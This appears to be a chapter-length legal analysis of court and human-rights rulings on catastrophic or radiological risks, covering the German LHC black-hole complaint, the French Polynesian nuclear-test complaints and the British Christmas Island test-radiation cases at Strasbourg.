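The most extreme claim concerned the Large Hadron Collider, which collides protons in a 27-kilometre ring under the border between Switzerland and France. CERN, the European physics organisation that runs it, had twenty member states at the time, including Germany. Under some theories of gravity, the collisions could create miniature black holes. A German woman living in Zurich feared that one of these could swallow the Earth, in the worst case within five years. She wanted the German government to press CERN to limit the collisions to energies that older colliders had already used safely.

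CERN's defenders answered that the black holes might never form, and that if they did, they should evaporate at once through a process the physicist Stephen Hawking had predicted. Even if Hawking was wrong, they argued, cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without damage. And if miniature black holes could destroy planets and stars, extremely dense bodies such as neutron stars should not have survived.

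German administrative courts refused to help her, and the Federal Constitutional Court (2010) declined to take up her complaint on 18 February. It did relax one requirement. Normally she would have had to finish her main lawsuit first, but the collider would reach the energy she feared before then, and winning later would be useless if the world had already been destroyed. The court therefore accepted that exhausting the emergency procedure was enough. The Human Rights Committee had been stricter in the Port Hope case, where the threatened harm was slower.

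She failed because she had not given a coherent account of the danger. Under a rule the Federal Constitutional Court had applied in *Chemical Weapons Storage* (1987), someone who complains of a lack of protection must show that the state has done nothing or that its measures are obviously inadequate. The judges now explained that she must first show that a danger exists. It isn't enough to point to isolated warnings and demand that the state disprove them.

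The court also said that a serious warning cannot rest on a general distrust of the laws of physics. A claimant must address the arguments against her at a reasonable scientific level, any extra assumptions must not contradict well-established knowledge, and others must be able to test the causal chain independently. The complainant had relied on ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which by her own account nobody had published or worked out even in outline. Her argument was also circular, because she inferred that the experiments were dangerous from the disasters she thought they might cause.

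### Does a bigger disaster lower the burden?

The court's two-part answer matters to anyone who warns of a catastrophe, including one from AI. Once a claimant has presented a coherent danger, the greater the threat to life, the less probable it has to be before the state must act. A disaster of "apocalyptic" proportions must be practically excluded. If scientists seriously discuss the possibility of such a disaster, or cannot fully exclude it, the state must take precautions, and if the state is itself involved in creating the risk, it must stop doing so.

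But the complainant must still give a coherent account of the danger, however great the harm would be. The court distinguished Kalkar, where everyone agreed that plutonium was deadly and argued only about whether engineers could contain it. In the collider case, it was disputed whether the collider posed any danger at all.

Requiring a plausible mechanism, however large the feared disaster, seems right. Otherwise, anyone could stop any experiment by imagining a large enough disaster. Someone could even claim that *cancelling* the collider would doom humanity by preventing a discovery we will later need to survive.

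Applying the test is harder. The judges accepted the government's assessment because most scientists thought the feared scenario was impossible, while the few who disagreed said only that nobody had refuted it. A court has good reason not to settle a dispute in physics on its own. But when experts estimate that a risk is extremely small, the chance that they have made a mistake can matter more than the estimate. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this argument about the collider in 2010.

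Suppose physicists put the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their reasoning is flawed, in which case the true chance is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the physicists' figure. With nearly seven billion people alive in 2010, that is an expected toll of about 7,000 deaths. CERN's case was stronger than this example because it did not depend on one theory. An error in Hawking's prediction would not have affected the evidence from cosmic rays and neutron stars. Still, the judges could have asked more about how likely an error was and how independent the assessors were of the people who wanted to run the experiment.

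The standard is also hard for ordinary citizens to meet, because they cannot be expected to produce physics of publishable quality. The court partly made up for this by requiring the government to consult all defensible scientific views and carry out a proper risk analysis, even if the claimant cannot argue at that level. It is unclear who could enforce this duty if no physicist is willing to bring a case. In practice, a claimant would need at least one qualified expert who had answered the main safety arguments.

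Press coverage paid less attention to these distinctions. One agency report carried the headline *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). That year an American court dismissed a suit by Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer. Zyga (2010) reported in *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* that the judge found no "credible threat of harm" and also said that the United States did not control the collider. The German court did not have to decide the equivalent question, whether Germany must protect people from an international organisation to which it belongs.

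In August 2008 other opponents, including the chemist Otto Rössler, relied on the right to life in asking the European Court of Human Rights for an emergency order to stop the collider from starting. The Court refused within days and does not appear to have published a reasoned ruling on the complaint. The collider started up that September. *Der Weltuntergang juristisch*, a notice in a German physics magazine, mentions lawsuits at the European level as well as in Germany.

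## French tests in the Pacific: Tauira (1995) and Bordes and Temeharo (1996)

On 13 June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced that France would resume nuclear testing in French Polynesia, its territory in the South Pacific, after a pause that had begun in April 1992. In a statement that the International Court of Justice later quoted, he promised a final series of eight tests, starting in September. France carried out six, all underground, on the atolls of Mururoa and Fangataufa between 5 September 1995 and January 1996. It has not tested a nuclear weapon since.

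Opponents challenged the tests before several international bodies. In August 1995 three members of a UN expert body, Bengoa, Koufa and Hatano, proposed in *Nuclear tests and the enjoyment of human rights* (1995) that the body call such tests a violation of the human rights of people living nearby. New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen a case from the 1970s, but the Court refused because its earlier judgment had dealt only with tests in the atmosphere. Rioting broke out in Tahiti, the territory's main island, the day after the first explosion, according to *Communication No. 46/1996* (1997), the UN Committee against Torture's decision on a complaint by thirteen residents. Other residents took complaints that the tests threatened their lives to the European Commission of Human Rights in Strasbourg, the UN Human Rights Committee in Geneva and a European Community court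 in Luxembourg, and lost in all three.

### Atmospheric and underground tests

France conducted 193 nuclear tests in Polynesia between 1966 and 1996, according to *Indemnisation des victimes d'essais nucléaires* (2026), a report by the French parliamentary television channel LCP. Until 1974 it exploded the bombs in the open air, and wind and rain carried radioactive fallout to inhabited islands. From 1975 it detonated them in shafts drilled deep into the atolls, where rock melted by the explosions trapped most of the radioactive material, though some could still escape through cracks or up the shaft. Health researchers usually count 41 atmospheric tests, but others count 46 because they include five safety trials, in which the military checked that an accident would not set off a full nuclear explosion.

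Most of the radiation that Polynesians received came from the atmospheric tests, but France did not accept individual complaints under the European Convention until 1981 or under the Covenant until 1984, too late to cover those tests. The residents therefore had to challenge the later, less dangerous tests, unless they could show that the earlier ones were still violating their rights.

### Two complaints from one group

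On 26 July 1995 Vaihere Bordes, Noël Tauira and John Temeharo, who all lived in Papeete, the capital of French Polynesia, complained to the Human Rights Committee. Bordes and Tauira also joined an application to the European Commission of Human Rights. This put their complaint to the Committee at risk because France had joined the Optional Protocol with a reservation, a statement that limits what a state accepts under a treaty. The reservation bars the Committee from considering an individual's complaint if another international body is examining "the same matter" or has already considered it.

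So the complainants split between the two cases. Bordes withdrew from the Strasbourg case on 17 August, and Tauira withdrew from the Geneva case a day later. France still objected that both complaints were about the same tests. The complainants' lawyer replied that the reservation applied only if the other body had ruled on the merits. The UN Human Rights Committee avoided that argument by noting that the two cases no longer had the same complainants.

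This reading was sensible, since Bordes had withdrawn her claim in Strasbourg before anyone there ruled on it. It also means that a group can put the same argument to two bodies by naming different applicants. That gained the applicants little here. France referred the Committee to its Strasbourg arguments, and the Committee gave much the same answer as the Strasbourg decision seven months earlier.

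### What the Strasbourg Commission required

The Strasbourg case, *Tauira v. France*, had nineteen applicants. Several had worked on Mururoa, and some had symptoms with no clear cause, such as paralysis, hair loss and peeling skin. They relied on their Convention rights to life, private and family life, and property, among others. They argued that the new tests would violate these rights and that the effects of the earlier tests were already violating them.

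The Commission rejected the application on 4 December 1995, after four of the six explosions. It reasoned that, in principle, the Convention's bodies find violations after they have happened. An applicant can complain of a future violation only in exceptional circumstances, such as a pending deportation, and must then produce reasonable and convincing evidence that the violation is likely to occur and will affect the applicant personally. The Commission added that "mere suspicion or conjecture" was not enough, a phrase quoted in European Voice's *Request denied for order to halt nuclear testing* (1995).

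The Commission also said that an applicant who objects to a dangerous technology must argue in detail that the authorities have taken too few precautions, and that this makes harm so probable that it amounts to a violation. Pointing to the risks of nuclear energy is not enough, because many human activities are risky. The possible harm must also not be too remote. A woman who lives beside a chemical plant could in principle meet this test by showing that inspectors had ignored three leaks, but proof that the chemicals are poisonous would not be enough on its own.

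None of the nineteen applicants met this standard. Three of the former workers gave no proof that they had worked on Mururoa, and three applicants did not say when they were there. The dates mattered because a man who arrived in 1985 could not have been exposed to fallout from a bomb exploded in the open air, as a man there in 1970 could have been. The Commission complained that it had not received a single hospital report, medical certificate or decision on a disability claim. Applicants who said the tests had damaged their property sent no documents about that either.

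The remaining applicants lived more than 1,000 kilometres from the test site. They feared that migrating fish would carry radioactivity to them, but the Commission thought this risk too remote to affect them directly.

Nobody disputed that the risk of contamination had fallen sharply since the tests moved underground. The Commission mentioned one accident, in July 1979, when engineers had to explode a device at a shallower depth than planned. It did not think this proved that France was now failing to prevent accidents. The applicants also warned that further explosions could break the atoll apart, but the Commission replied that scientists disagreed about this and that it could not judge whose reports were right.

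### Was the case badly argued?

In a 1997 commentary on the decision, a Swiss lawyer put much of the blame on the applicants. He regretted the result because he believed nuclear tests on Mururoa could in principle violate the right to life. But he described the application as politically motivated and based on general reports and magazine articles, which made it easy to reject. The only medical report, from a clinic in Bonn, concerned a former worker who had suffered from fever, tiredness and breathlessness. It contained no full diagnosis, and the doctors wrote it only after the case had begun. The lawyer thought the applicants needed treatment records going back years.

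This is fair for documents the applicants could have obtained themselves, such as a payslip, a title deed or a doctor's letter. It is less fair for medical files, because the applicants said the authorities had refused to show them theirs. The Commission replied that they had not supported this allegation either, and a copy of one unanswered request might have helped them. Still, a state benefits from its own secrecy when it keeps the records and wins because the other side has none.

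Better records would also not have solved the main problem, which was to show what an explosion deep inside the atoll would do to a former worker in 1995. A complete medical file could have helped him show past harm, such as illness caused by fallout in 1970.

### The evidence in Geneva

Bordes and Temeharo lived about 1,200 kilometres from the test site and did not claim to be ill. At first they challenged Chirac's decision. After the tests began, they argued that the explosions had increased the risk to their lives and their families.

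The complainants wanted the Committee to ask France not to test until an independent international commission had found the tests safe. The Committee declined in July 1995 and again in the autumn, and its decision on the case gives no reasons for the refusals. Such requests are usually made to prevent irreparable harm. A dose of radiation would be irreparable harm, but the complainants had not yet shown that they were likely to receive one. The refusals meant that any ruling would come too late to stop the tests, and the Committee decided the case on 22 July 1996, six months after the last explosion.

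France described the geology of Mururoa in detail and denied that earlier tests had cracked the atoll in a way that would let radiation escape. It said that radioactivity at Mururoa was the same as on other South Pacific islands. In 1994 the level of caesium-137, a product of nuclear explosions and reactors, was three times higher in France than in French Polynesia, partly because of the Chernobyl accident. France argued that the ocean would dilute any radioactive material that reached the lagoons until it was harmless. It also listed visits it had allowed by outside scientists, including a mission led by vulcanologist Haroun Tazieff in 1982, one from New Zealand, Australia and Papua New Guinea in 1983, and one by Jacques Cousteau in 1987.

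The complainants' lawyer replied that France was quoting the reports selectively, because they also warned that radioactive particles could escape from the shafts. She pointed to iodine-131 and caesium-134 in the Mururoa lagoon, and to criticism by Médecins Sans Frontières that nobody was monitoring the population's health. She also suspected a link between the tests and ciguatera, food poisoning caused by a toxin that enters fish from algae on dead coral.

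Both sides' evidence had gaps. The caesium figures came from a year without tests, so they reflected contamination left from earlier ones and could not show whether the next explosion would leak. The iodine was more informative because iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so any that scientists found after the new tests had probably escaped from one of them. But a leak into a lagoon did not show that people in Papeete would receive a dangerous dose, and the lawyer had no measurements that connected the two.

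### The act of government

France also argued that the complainants had not exhausted domestic remedies, because they could have asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul Chirac's decision. Greenpeace France had already tried this, but the court dismissed its case on 29 September 1995 without considering whether the tests were safe (*Association X, requête numéro 171277*).

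The judges applied the doctrine of the *acte de gouvernement*, or act of government, under which French courts do not review certain executive decisions, including those inseparable from foreign relations. France had suspended testing in 1992 to support a diplomatic initiative on disarmament and extended the pause in 1993 after other nuclear powers suspended their own tests. Chirac had then decided to resume before negotiations on a test ban treaty. The judges concluded that this decision was part of the conduct of foreign relations and that no court could review it. They had taken the same view in 1975 of the security zone around the test sites.

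In January 1996 France told the Committee that nobody could assume such a challenge would be futile. That is hard to defend, because the Conseil d'État had rejected exactly that challenge less than four months earlier. France's argument that the complainants could have claimed compensation was slightly better, since the French state can be liable for some harm even when it is not at fault. But compensation would not have stopped a test, and the two complainants were healthy, so they had no illness to claim for.

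The Conseil d'État's reasoning is persuasive on whether France should test, which was bound up with the treaty negotiations, but less so on how France tested. A court could check whether anyone was measuring radioactivity in fish, or had a plan for warning the nearest islands, without interfering in diplomacy. But Greenpeace had asked for the whole decision to be annulled, so the judges did not have to separate the two questions. The Canadian Supreme Court had been bolder ten years earlier, when it held that courts could review the cabinet's decision on cruise missile tests.

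The doctrine probably helped Bordes and Temeharo satisfy the exhaustion rule, because complainants do not have to try a remedy that does not exist. But it also meant that no French court had heard the scientists and established the facts, so the Committee received two sets of conflicting reports. The Committee did not rule on domestic remedies, because it had already decided that the complainants were not victims.

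### "Real" and "imminent" threats

In paragraph 5.4 of its decision, the Committee wrote that a victim must show either that the state has already harmed her enjoyment of a right or that there is a "real threat" of such harm. It cited *E.W.*, the first Dutch missile case, where it had looked for an existing or imminent violation. In paragraph 5.5, it asked whether the tests presented an "imminent threat" to the two complainants' rights and concluded that the complainants had not substantiated a "real threat".

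A real threat is probable enough to take seriously, while an imminent one must also be close in time. The difference doesn't matter for a prisoner who is due to hang on Friday, but it does for slow diseases. Suppose a woman eats badly contaminated fish in 1995 and the radiation gives her cancer in 2015. In 1995 the threat to her life is already real, but her death is not imminent. She can complain as soon as she has evidence of the dose if the Committee requires only a real threat, but if it requires her death to be imminent, she has to wait until she is dying, when the state can no longer protect her. Requiring only a real threat is clearly better for slow diseases.

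The UN Human Rights Committee probably did not mean to change its test from an "imminent" threat to a "real" one. The English text of its *Communication No 645/1995* (1996) refers to a "real threat" at the end of paragraph 5.5, but the French version refers to an imminent one. The English text is the original and so carries more weight, but if the members had chosen "real" deliberately, somebody would presumably have noticed the difference. Ten years later, in *Aalbersberg*, the Committee went back to "imminent". A future complainant can quote paragraph 5.4, but it is weak support for a change in the test.

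The English version of paragraph 5.5 also contains a stray "not". Read literally, it means the complainants had failed to substantiate a claim that the tests "did not place them in a position" to call themselves victims, when they had claimed the opposite. The French text does not have this mistake, and paragraph 5.7 makes the intended result clear, so the error had no practical effect. More seriously, the Committee never explained which part of the evidence fell short. If it had found that the measured doses were too low or that Papeete was too far away, the next complainant would have known what to prove.

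In paragraph 5.6 the Committee considered the claim that more explosions would fracture the atolls and cause a catastrophic accident. It called this claim "highly controversial even in concerned scientific circles" and said it could not determine whether the claim was correct. The Committee then held that the complainants were not victims (5.7), left France's other objections undecided (5.8), and repeated its 1984 condemnation of nuclear weapons (5.9). Its French member, Christine Chanet, took no part in the case.

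### Who loses when experts disagree?

The Commission and the Committee both counted the scientific dispute about the atolls against the complainants. One practical reason is that neither body employed geologists, and the Committee decides complaints on written submissions. Another is that a complainant normally has to prove her claim, and evenly balanced evidence does not prove it.

But neither case had reached the merits. The bodies were only deciding whether to examine the claims, and a serious dispute between qualified scientists is a good reason to examine a claim. France also controlled access to the atolls and held most of the measurements. If any disagreement between experts is enough to defeat a claim at this stage, a government can avoid a hearing by finding one respectable scientist who supports its position.

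Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later applied a test in the particle collider case that obliges the state to take precautions when there is serious scientific discussion of an enormous disaster. The controversy over Mururoa would have helped Bordes and Temeharo under that test. Unlike the woman who feared the collider, they could also describe how the disaster might happen. Explosions could crack the limestone, the flank of the atoll could slide into the sea, and radioactive material could escape. It is unclear whether this would have been a large enough disaster to meet the test.

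The Committee could have admitted the complaint and asked France for its monitoring data. It would probably still have found no violation, given the distance to Papeete, but it would have based that finding on evidence about radiation and precautions, and the residents would have seen the data.

### The case in Luxembourg

Three other residents of Tahiti relied on European Community law. The Euratom Treaty, which governs nuclear energy in what is now the European Union, requires a member state planning "particularly dangerous experiments" to take additional safety measures and first get the opinion of the European Commission, the Community's executive (a different body from the European Commission of Human Rights). If the experiments could affect another member state's territory, the Commission must also agree to them. The nearest territory of another member state was Pitcairn, a British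 island about 800 kilometres from Mururoa.

France held the first test before sending the Commission the relevant documents, according to CORDIS's *Commission publishes draft report on French nuclear tests*. Three Commission officials visited the sites in September 1995. They found the monitoring generally satisfactory but could not enter some facilities. On 23 October the Commission concluded that the tests posed no perceptible risk of significant exposure to radiation, so the rule did not apply.

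The residents asked the Court of First Instance of the European Communities to suspend that decision. They argued, among other things, that the Commission had violated their right to life by failing to protect them from radiation and from tidal waves that a landslide on the atoll could cause. The court's president dismissed the request in *Marie-Thérèse Danielsson, Pierre Largenteau and Edwin Haoa v Commission* (1995) on 22 December, days before the fifth explosion, without considering the right to life. Under Community law, people could challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it affected them differently from everybody else, and this one affected the three residents "in the same way as any other person residing in Polynesia".

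This standard was much harder to meet than the Human Rights Committee's, because it would have excluded the three applicants even if the nuclear tests had personally injured them, if their neighbours faced the same injury. The president said they were still protected because they could go to national courts, which can refer questions of Community law to Luxembourg. But the Conseil d'État had ruled twelve weeks earlier that no court could review the decision to test.

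### What researchers found about the atmospheric tests

Most later research has looked at thyroid cancer, because nuclear explosions produce radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. Sébastien Nunez's chapter of *OverView of infectious and non-infectious diseases in French Polynesia in 2025* reports that French Polynesia had 37.4 new cases of thyroid cancer a year per 100,000 people between 1998 and 2002, the highest rate in the world at the time.

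Nobody had measured most people's doses during the tests, so scientists had to reconstruct them. *Behavior and Food Consumption Pattern of the French Polynesian Population* describes how they combined what they knew about the fallout from each important test with information about how people lived and what they ate and drank. Most of the dose to the thyroid came from swallowing or inhaling iodine-131. The rest came from short-lived forms of iodine, radioactive material on the ground and caesium in food. The method involves a good deal of guesswork, because few people can remember what they drank as children in 1968.

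The first results, published in 2010, compared 229 people who had thyroid cancer with 373 similar people who did not. The researchers found a higher risk among people with higher doses, although the doses were low and the data sparse. They then enlarged the study and used declassified military reports, which showed more fallout than the earlier estimates. *Assessment of Differentiated Thyroid Carcinomas in French Polynesia After Atmospheric Nuclear Tests*, published in 2023, covers 395 patients and 555 people without the disease. This time the researchers found no clear link between dose and cancer risk. Using a risk model, they estimated that the tests accounted for 2.3 per cent of the lifetime risk of thyroid cancer.

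If that share applied to the 395 patients, the tests would have caused about nine of their cancers. The lack of a clear link is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because when researchers misjudge individual doses, they put some highly exposed people in the low-dose group and vice versa, which tends to hide a real effect. But a large effect would probably have shown up.

Other evidence also suggests that factors besides the tests contributed to the high rate of thyroid cancer in French Polynesia. Nunez notes that the disease was even more common in New Caledonia, a French territory that had no tests and is more than 4,500 kilometres from Mururoa. In French Polynesia the rate was almost the same among people born before 1950 and people born after, although a child's thyroid is much more sensitive to radiation than an adult's. Doctors also find more small tumours when they do more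 ultrasound scans. *Genetic factors for differentiated thyroid cancer in French Polynesia* adds that obesity and large numbers of pregnancies, both common in the territory, could explain part of the high rate.

*Cancer mortality in French Polynesia between 1984 and 1992* reports fourteen deaths from thyroid cancer, all among people who had been living more than 1,000 kilometres from Mururoa. The researchers took this as a sign that fallout was not the cause. Distance is weak evidence, however, because fallout from several tests reached Tahiti, where more than half the population lived. Their stronger evidence was that all fourteen had been at least 20 when the tests began.

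The highest estimate of exposure came from Sébastien Philippe, a researcher at Princeton, and the journalist Tomas Statius, who went through declassified documents in 2021. They concluded that a single test in July 1974 could have given about 110,000 people, some 90 per cent of the population, a dose above one millisievert, the usual annual limit for the public. This is compatible with the small share of cancers that the thyroid study attributed to the tests. If each of those people had received exactly one millisievert, the standard assumption about radiation risk would imply five or six extra cancer deaths among them, compared with about 22,000 cancer deaths from other causes. Some people received more. Only about 500 people lived within 500 kilometres of the test sites, and a study of the whole territory can easily miss a higher risk among so few.

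### The atolls since 1996

After the last test, France asked the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body, to organise a study of Mururoa and Fangataufa. The scientists, who reported in 1998, found several kilograms of plutonium in the sediment of the lagoons, nearly all from the period of atmospheric testing. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, was also leaking into the water from cavities left by the underground explosions. They concluded that the material remaining on the atolls would cause no illness that doctors could diagnose or statisticians could detect, now or in the future. The study did not settle how much radiation people had received during the atmospheric tests.

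The complainants' lawyer was right that the underground shafts were not perfectly sealed, but the leaks were far too small to endanger people in Tahiti, as France had said. The fear of a landslide also had some basis, and France still runs instruments on the north-eastern side of Mururoa to give warning if part of the atoll begins to slide. No collapse on the scale the complainants feared has happened in the thirty years since the six tests, although this does not prove that the risk was negligible in 1995.

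### The parliamentary inquiry

French politicians have gone further than any of the courts, with a National Assembly inquiry into the tests' health effects, the environmental damage and the treatment of victims. In one hearing, the inquiry questioned the researchers behind the thyroid study about their 2.3 per cent estimate. It ended early when President Macron dissolved the Assembly in June 2024, and a second inquiry took over. In January 2025, the second inquiry heard from Association 193, a Polynesian victims' group named after the number of tests (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 3*, 2025).

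The second inquiry concluded in 2025 that France should ask for forgiveness and change how it compensates victims. Both houses of parliament passed the resulting compensation bill unanimously at first reading. LCP reported that the Assembly gave the bill final approval on 1 December 2026, after the government had tried and failed to rewrite much of it.

French Polynesia's assembly apologised in July 2026, sixty years after the first test, for its 1964 decision to hand the two atolls to the French state. Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Nucléaire : l’Assemblée polynésienne reconnaît sa responsabilité et demande pardon* (2026) reports that the assembly acknowledged its share of responsibility for the testing centre.

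Afis, a French association that promotes scientific reasoning, did not welcome the new law. Its *Essais nucléaires en Polynésie* (2026), published on 4 December, warns against confusing compensation with effects on health. The thyroid research supports that warning for the population as a whole. It is much less conclusive about people who were small children on the islands nearest to Mururoa before 1975, and none of the 1995 complaints was about them.

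## British test radiation: L.C.B. and McGinley and Egan (1998)

On 9 June 1998 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against three people who blamed their illnesses on British nuclear tests. Two had served at the tests, and the third was the daughter of a man who had. Their cases got further than the complaints about Port Hope, the Dutch missiles and Mururoa, because the Court decided whether the state had broken the Convention. In doing so it recognised a duty to protect life and a duty to let people find out what a dangerous activity may have done to them, and later claimants successfully relied on both.

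### A father at Christmas Island

More than 20,000 servicemen took part in Britain's nuclear tests in Australia and the Pacific. Six of the explosions were at Christmas Island, a Pacific atoll now part of Kiribati, between November 1957 and September 1958. Each time, officers ordered the men to line up in the open, face away from the explosion and keep their eyes covered until twenty seconds after the blast.

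The daughter, whom the European Court of Human Rights called L.C.B., said the men were lined up to see what radiation did to them. She cited a 1953 military paper requesting tests on "men with and without various types of protection". The government said the line-up protected the men from eye damage and flying debris. It added that such an experiment would have been pointless because the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already provided a great deal of information. The Court did not decide who was right.

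L.C.B.'s father, a catering assistant in the Royal Air Force, was present at four of the tests and helped to clean up afterwards. L.C.B. was born in April 1966, and doctors diagnosed her with leukaemia in about October 1970. She had chemotherapy until she was ten and missed half of primary school. Her hospital admission records listed "Father – Radiation exposure" under possible causes.

Nobody measured his dose, because the military gave film badges to only about 1,000 people on the island, mostly civilians working in controlled areas. The badges turn black when radiation hits them. The government said that everyone had worn badges at earlier tests in Australia and that men with ordinary duties had received no measurable dose. It therefore put his dose at effectively zero.

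### What the 1966 cut-off left of the case

The Court could not consider whether the military should have measured her father's dose in 1958, because Britain accepted complaints only about events after 13 January 1966. She also had not raised this point before the European Commission of Human Rights, and that alone would have excluded it.

She could still complain that nobody had warned her parents. But she was conceived in about July 1965, so the Court could not consider the failure to warn her parents before then, when a warning might have helped them decide whether to have a child. The period it could consider ran from three months before her birth to her diagnosis. A warning in that period could only have led doctors to monitor her and perhaps find the leukaemia sooner.

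The government tried to have even this part of the case declared inadmissible. It argued that L.C.B. was not a victim, because her father's dose was zero and there was no evidence that a father's exposure causes leukaemia in his child. In its decision of 28 November 1995, the Commission left both questions for the merits because they were closely tied to the substance of the claim, and said the case raised "complex and serious issues".

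Six days later, the same Commission rejected the Tahitian complaint in *Tauira*, partly because it could not choose between conflicting scientific reports, although it had treated a scientific dispute as a reason to hear L.C.B.'s case. She probably fared better because she was already seriously ill, whereas most of the Tahitians feared future harm.

The government also said that she should have sued in Britain first. The Commission replied that she did not have to pursue a remedy with no prospect of success, and that no veteran or veteran's relative had ever won damages, because none had proved that the tests caused an illness. This was more generous than the Human Rights Committee's ruling on Port Hope, although the Commission had a record of failed lawsuits to rely on and the Committee did not. L.C.B. therefore got her hearing because causation was so hard to prove, but she still had to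 prove it there.

### The duty to take "appropriate steps"

The Court began with the state's duty to take "appropriate steps" to protect life. The Commission had found a similar duty in Article 2 in a 1978 vaccination case, but *L.C.B.* appears to be the first judgment in which the Court adopted it. The Court also drew on *Guerra v. Italy*, decided four months earlier. In that case it held that Italy had violated the right to private and family life by not informing people near a chemical factory about the danger. The Court applied the duty to protect life to policing in *Osman* later in 1998, and in 2004 it found a breach of that duty in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, after a methane explosion at a rubbish dump.

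Nobody claimed that Britain had meant to kill L.C.B., so the judges asked whether it had done everything it could have been required to do to stop her life from being "avoidably put at risk".

The Court first considered what officials could have believed about her father between 1966 and 1970. Measurements on the island at the time of the tests showed no dangerous radiation where ordinary servicemen were stationed. L.C.B.'s expert, an engineer who studied photographs of the explosion of 28 April 1958, estimated that the bomb went off at 1,000 to 1,250 metres. At that height it would have sucked up debris from the surface and could have scattered it as fallout over 50 to 100 miles. The government said the bomb went off at 2,500 metres, where any fallout would have risen into the upper atmosphere. The Court did not decide which height was correct, but it held that the measurements gave officials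 good reason to be confident that her father had not received a dangerous dose.

The judges then said that even if officials had reason to worry about the father, Britain had to warn the parents only if it had seemed likely at the time that his exposure might have created a real risk to his daughter's health. They were not satisfied that a father's exposure to radiation causes leukaemia in a child conceived afterwards, and if that link was still unproven in the 1990s, officials could not have been expected to act on it in the 1960s.

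They also doubted that a warning would have helped. L.C.B.'s expert, the American biostatistician Irwin Bross, said that doctors could treat childhood leukaemia successfully by the early 1960s. The government's expert, a professor of children's cancer medicine, replied that this was true of lymphatic leukaemia, but that L.C.B. seemed to have had the myeloid form, which had no truly effective treatment in the 1960s. By 1998 nobody could check which form it was.

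The Court unanimously found no violation. But it said it was "perhaps arguable" that, if there had been reason to think L.C.B. was in danger, officials should have told her parents, whether or not they thought the information would help her. This would have been a separate duty to be honest with people about a risk to life. The Court did not need to decide whether it existed.

### Did the Court ask for too much proof?

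On the causal link, the Court relied on *Reay and Hope v. British Nuclear Fuels*, the 1993 English case about Martin Gardner's Sellafield study. One plaintiff had leukaemia and the other non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. Mr Justice French called Gardner's work "a good study, well carried out and presented", but would not rely on it until other studies confirmed it. He concluded that "the scales tilt decisively in favour of the defendants".

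L.C.B. argued that he had relied too much on the studies of Japanese survivors' children. She said the researchers had collected their data from a hostile population in the chaos after the bombings, and only from 1947 to 1951. The government pointed to a larger study of 30,000 survivors' children born between 1946 and 1982, which found no statistically significant increase in leukaemia.

That study is good evidence against a large effect. About one child in 2,000 develops leukaemia, so one would expect about 15 cases among 30,000 children. Researchers would probably notice if the number doubled to 30, but they could easily attribute an increase to 20 to chance. Gardner's figures implied a risk several times higher for the children of the most exposed fathers, which is hard to reconcile with the Japanese results. L.C.B. also cited a study that found 50 per cent more mutations in children whose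 parents had been exposed to radiation from Chernobyl, but a higher mutation rate does not show that more children develop leukaemia.

The Court was therefore probably right that nobody had established the link. Its use of the English case is more questionable. Mr Justice French had to decide whether radiation had more probably than not contributed to two illnesses, which is the right test for a damages claim. A warning can be justified on much weaker evidence. Doctors, for example, tell patients about side effects that only one person in a thousand suffers.

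There was some cause for concern at the time. In 1947 Britain's Medical Research Council reported that in experiments "even the smallest doses of radiation produce a genetic effect". According to the Commission's decision, in 1955 Prime Minister Anthony Eden saw a progress report on the genetic effects, and a letter from his office recorded his comment, "a pity but we cannot help it". In 1960 the Medical Research Council repeated that it had no grounds for believing in a safe threshold.

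But these were warnings about mutations in general, not about leukaemia in servicemen's children. Officials in 1966 would have had to tell thousands of families about a danger that nobody could describe or measure, and many of them would have worried for no reason. The better argument for L.C.B. is that the state could have given her father whatever information it had about his exposure and let the family's doctor decide what to do with it.

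### How the missing records worked against her

The Court had no record of the father's own dose, so it relied on the government's general measurements from the island, which could not show how much radiation he had received during a clean-up.

L.C.B. also told the Commission that her father suffered blisters and nausea after the explosions and that the medical unit on the island had treated him. The Court said it had seen no evidence to prove that he had ever reported symptoms. She could not have produced any medical notes if the unit had kept none or the military had lost them.

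Some of this ignorance seems to have been deliberate. On 15 July 1958 officers discussed whether to take blood samples from men going to Christmas Island. One objected that if a man who had been found healthy later developed leukaemia, it might be hard to refute a claim that radiation was the cause. They decided to test only those assigned to the "forward area", nearest the explosions. L.C.B. submitted an account of this meeting to the Commission.

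A court can respond to such evidence by reversing the burden of proof, so that a state that chose not to keep records has to show that the dose was safe. The 1966 cut-off was an obstacle because the Court could not hold Britain responsible for a decision made in 1958. The Court could still have considered that decision when weighing the evidence, and it is unclear why it did not. She would still have lost, because she had no proof that a father's radiation dose could cause a child's leukaemia.

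### McGinley and Egan ask for the records

The other two applicants, in the European Court of Human Rights case *McGinley and Egan v. the United Kingdom* (1998), had attended the tests themselves. They accepted that they could not complain about the tests, so they complained about what happened when they tried to find out whether radiation had harmed them. Their main claims were about the right to a fair hearing (Article 6 of the Convention, unrelated to Article 6 of the Covenant) and the right to private and family life (Article 8).

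Kenneth McGinley was a 19-year-old army engineer when he arrived on the island, and he was about 25 miles from five of the explosions. He said that four days after the first one he went to the medical officer with nausea, diarrhoea and blisters, but no record of the treatment has turned up. In 1984 he applied for a larger war pension, blaming radiation for his infertility, arthritis and skin condition. The Ministry of Defence replied that his exposure was "ZERO". A dermatologist recommended consulting a radiation expert, but the pensions department declined because the ministry had already said there was no exposure. The main evidence about the tests' safety therefore came from the ministry that had run them. A tribunal dismissed his appeal in 1988.

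Edward Egan was a stoker on a navy ship that he said was 15 to 20 miles from the explosion. The ministry first put the distance at 70 miles and later at 60. In 1965 doctors found that he had sarcoidosis, a disease that forms small nodules in the lungs and other organs. He lost his pension appeal in 1972, after a chest physician reported that no published case linked the disease to an atomic explosion.

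Under the pension rules, McGinley and Egan only had to raise a reasonable doubt, with reliable evidence, about whether radiation had caused their illnesses, whereas an ordinary civil court would have required them to prove that it probably had. A medical note from May 1958 about blisters might have been enough, so the missing records could have been decisive in their cases.

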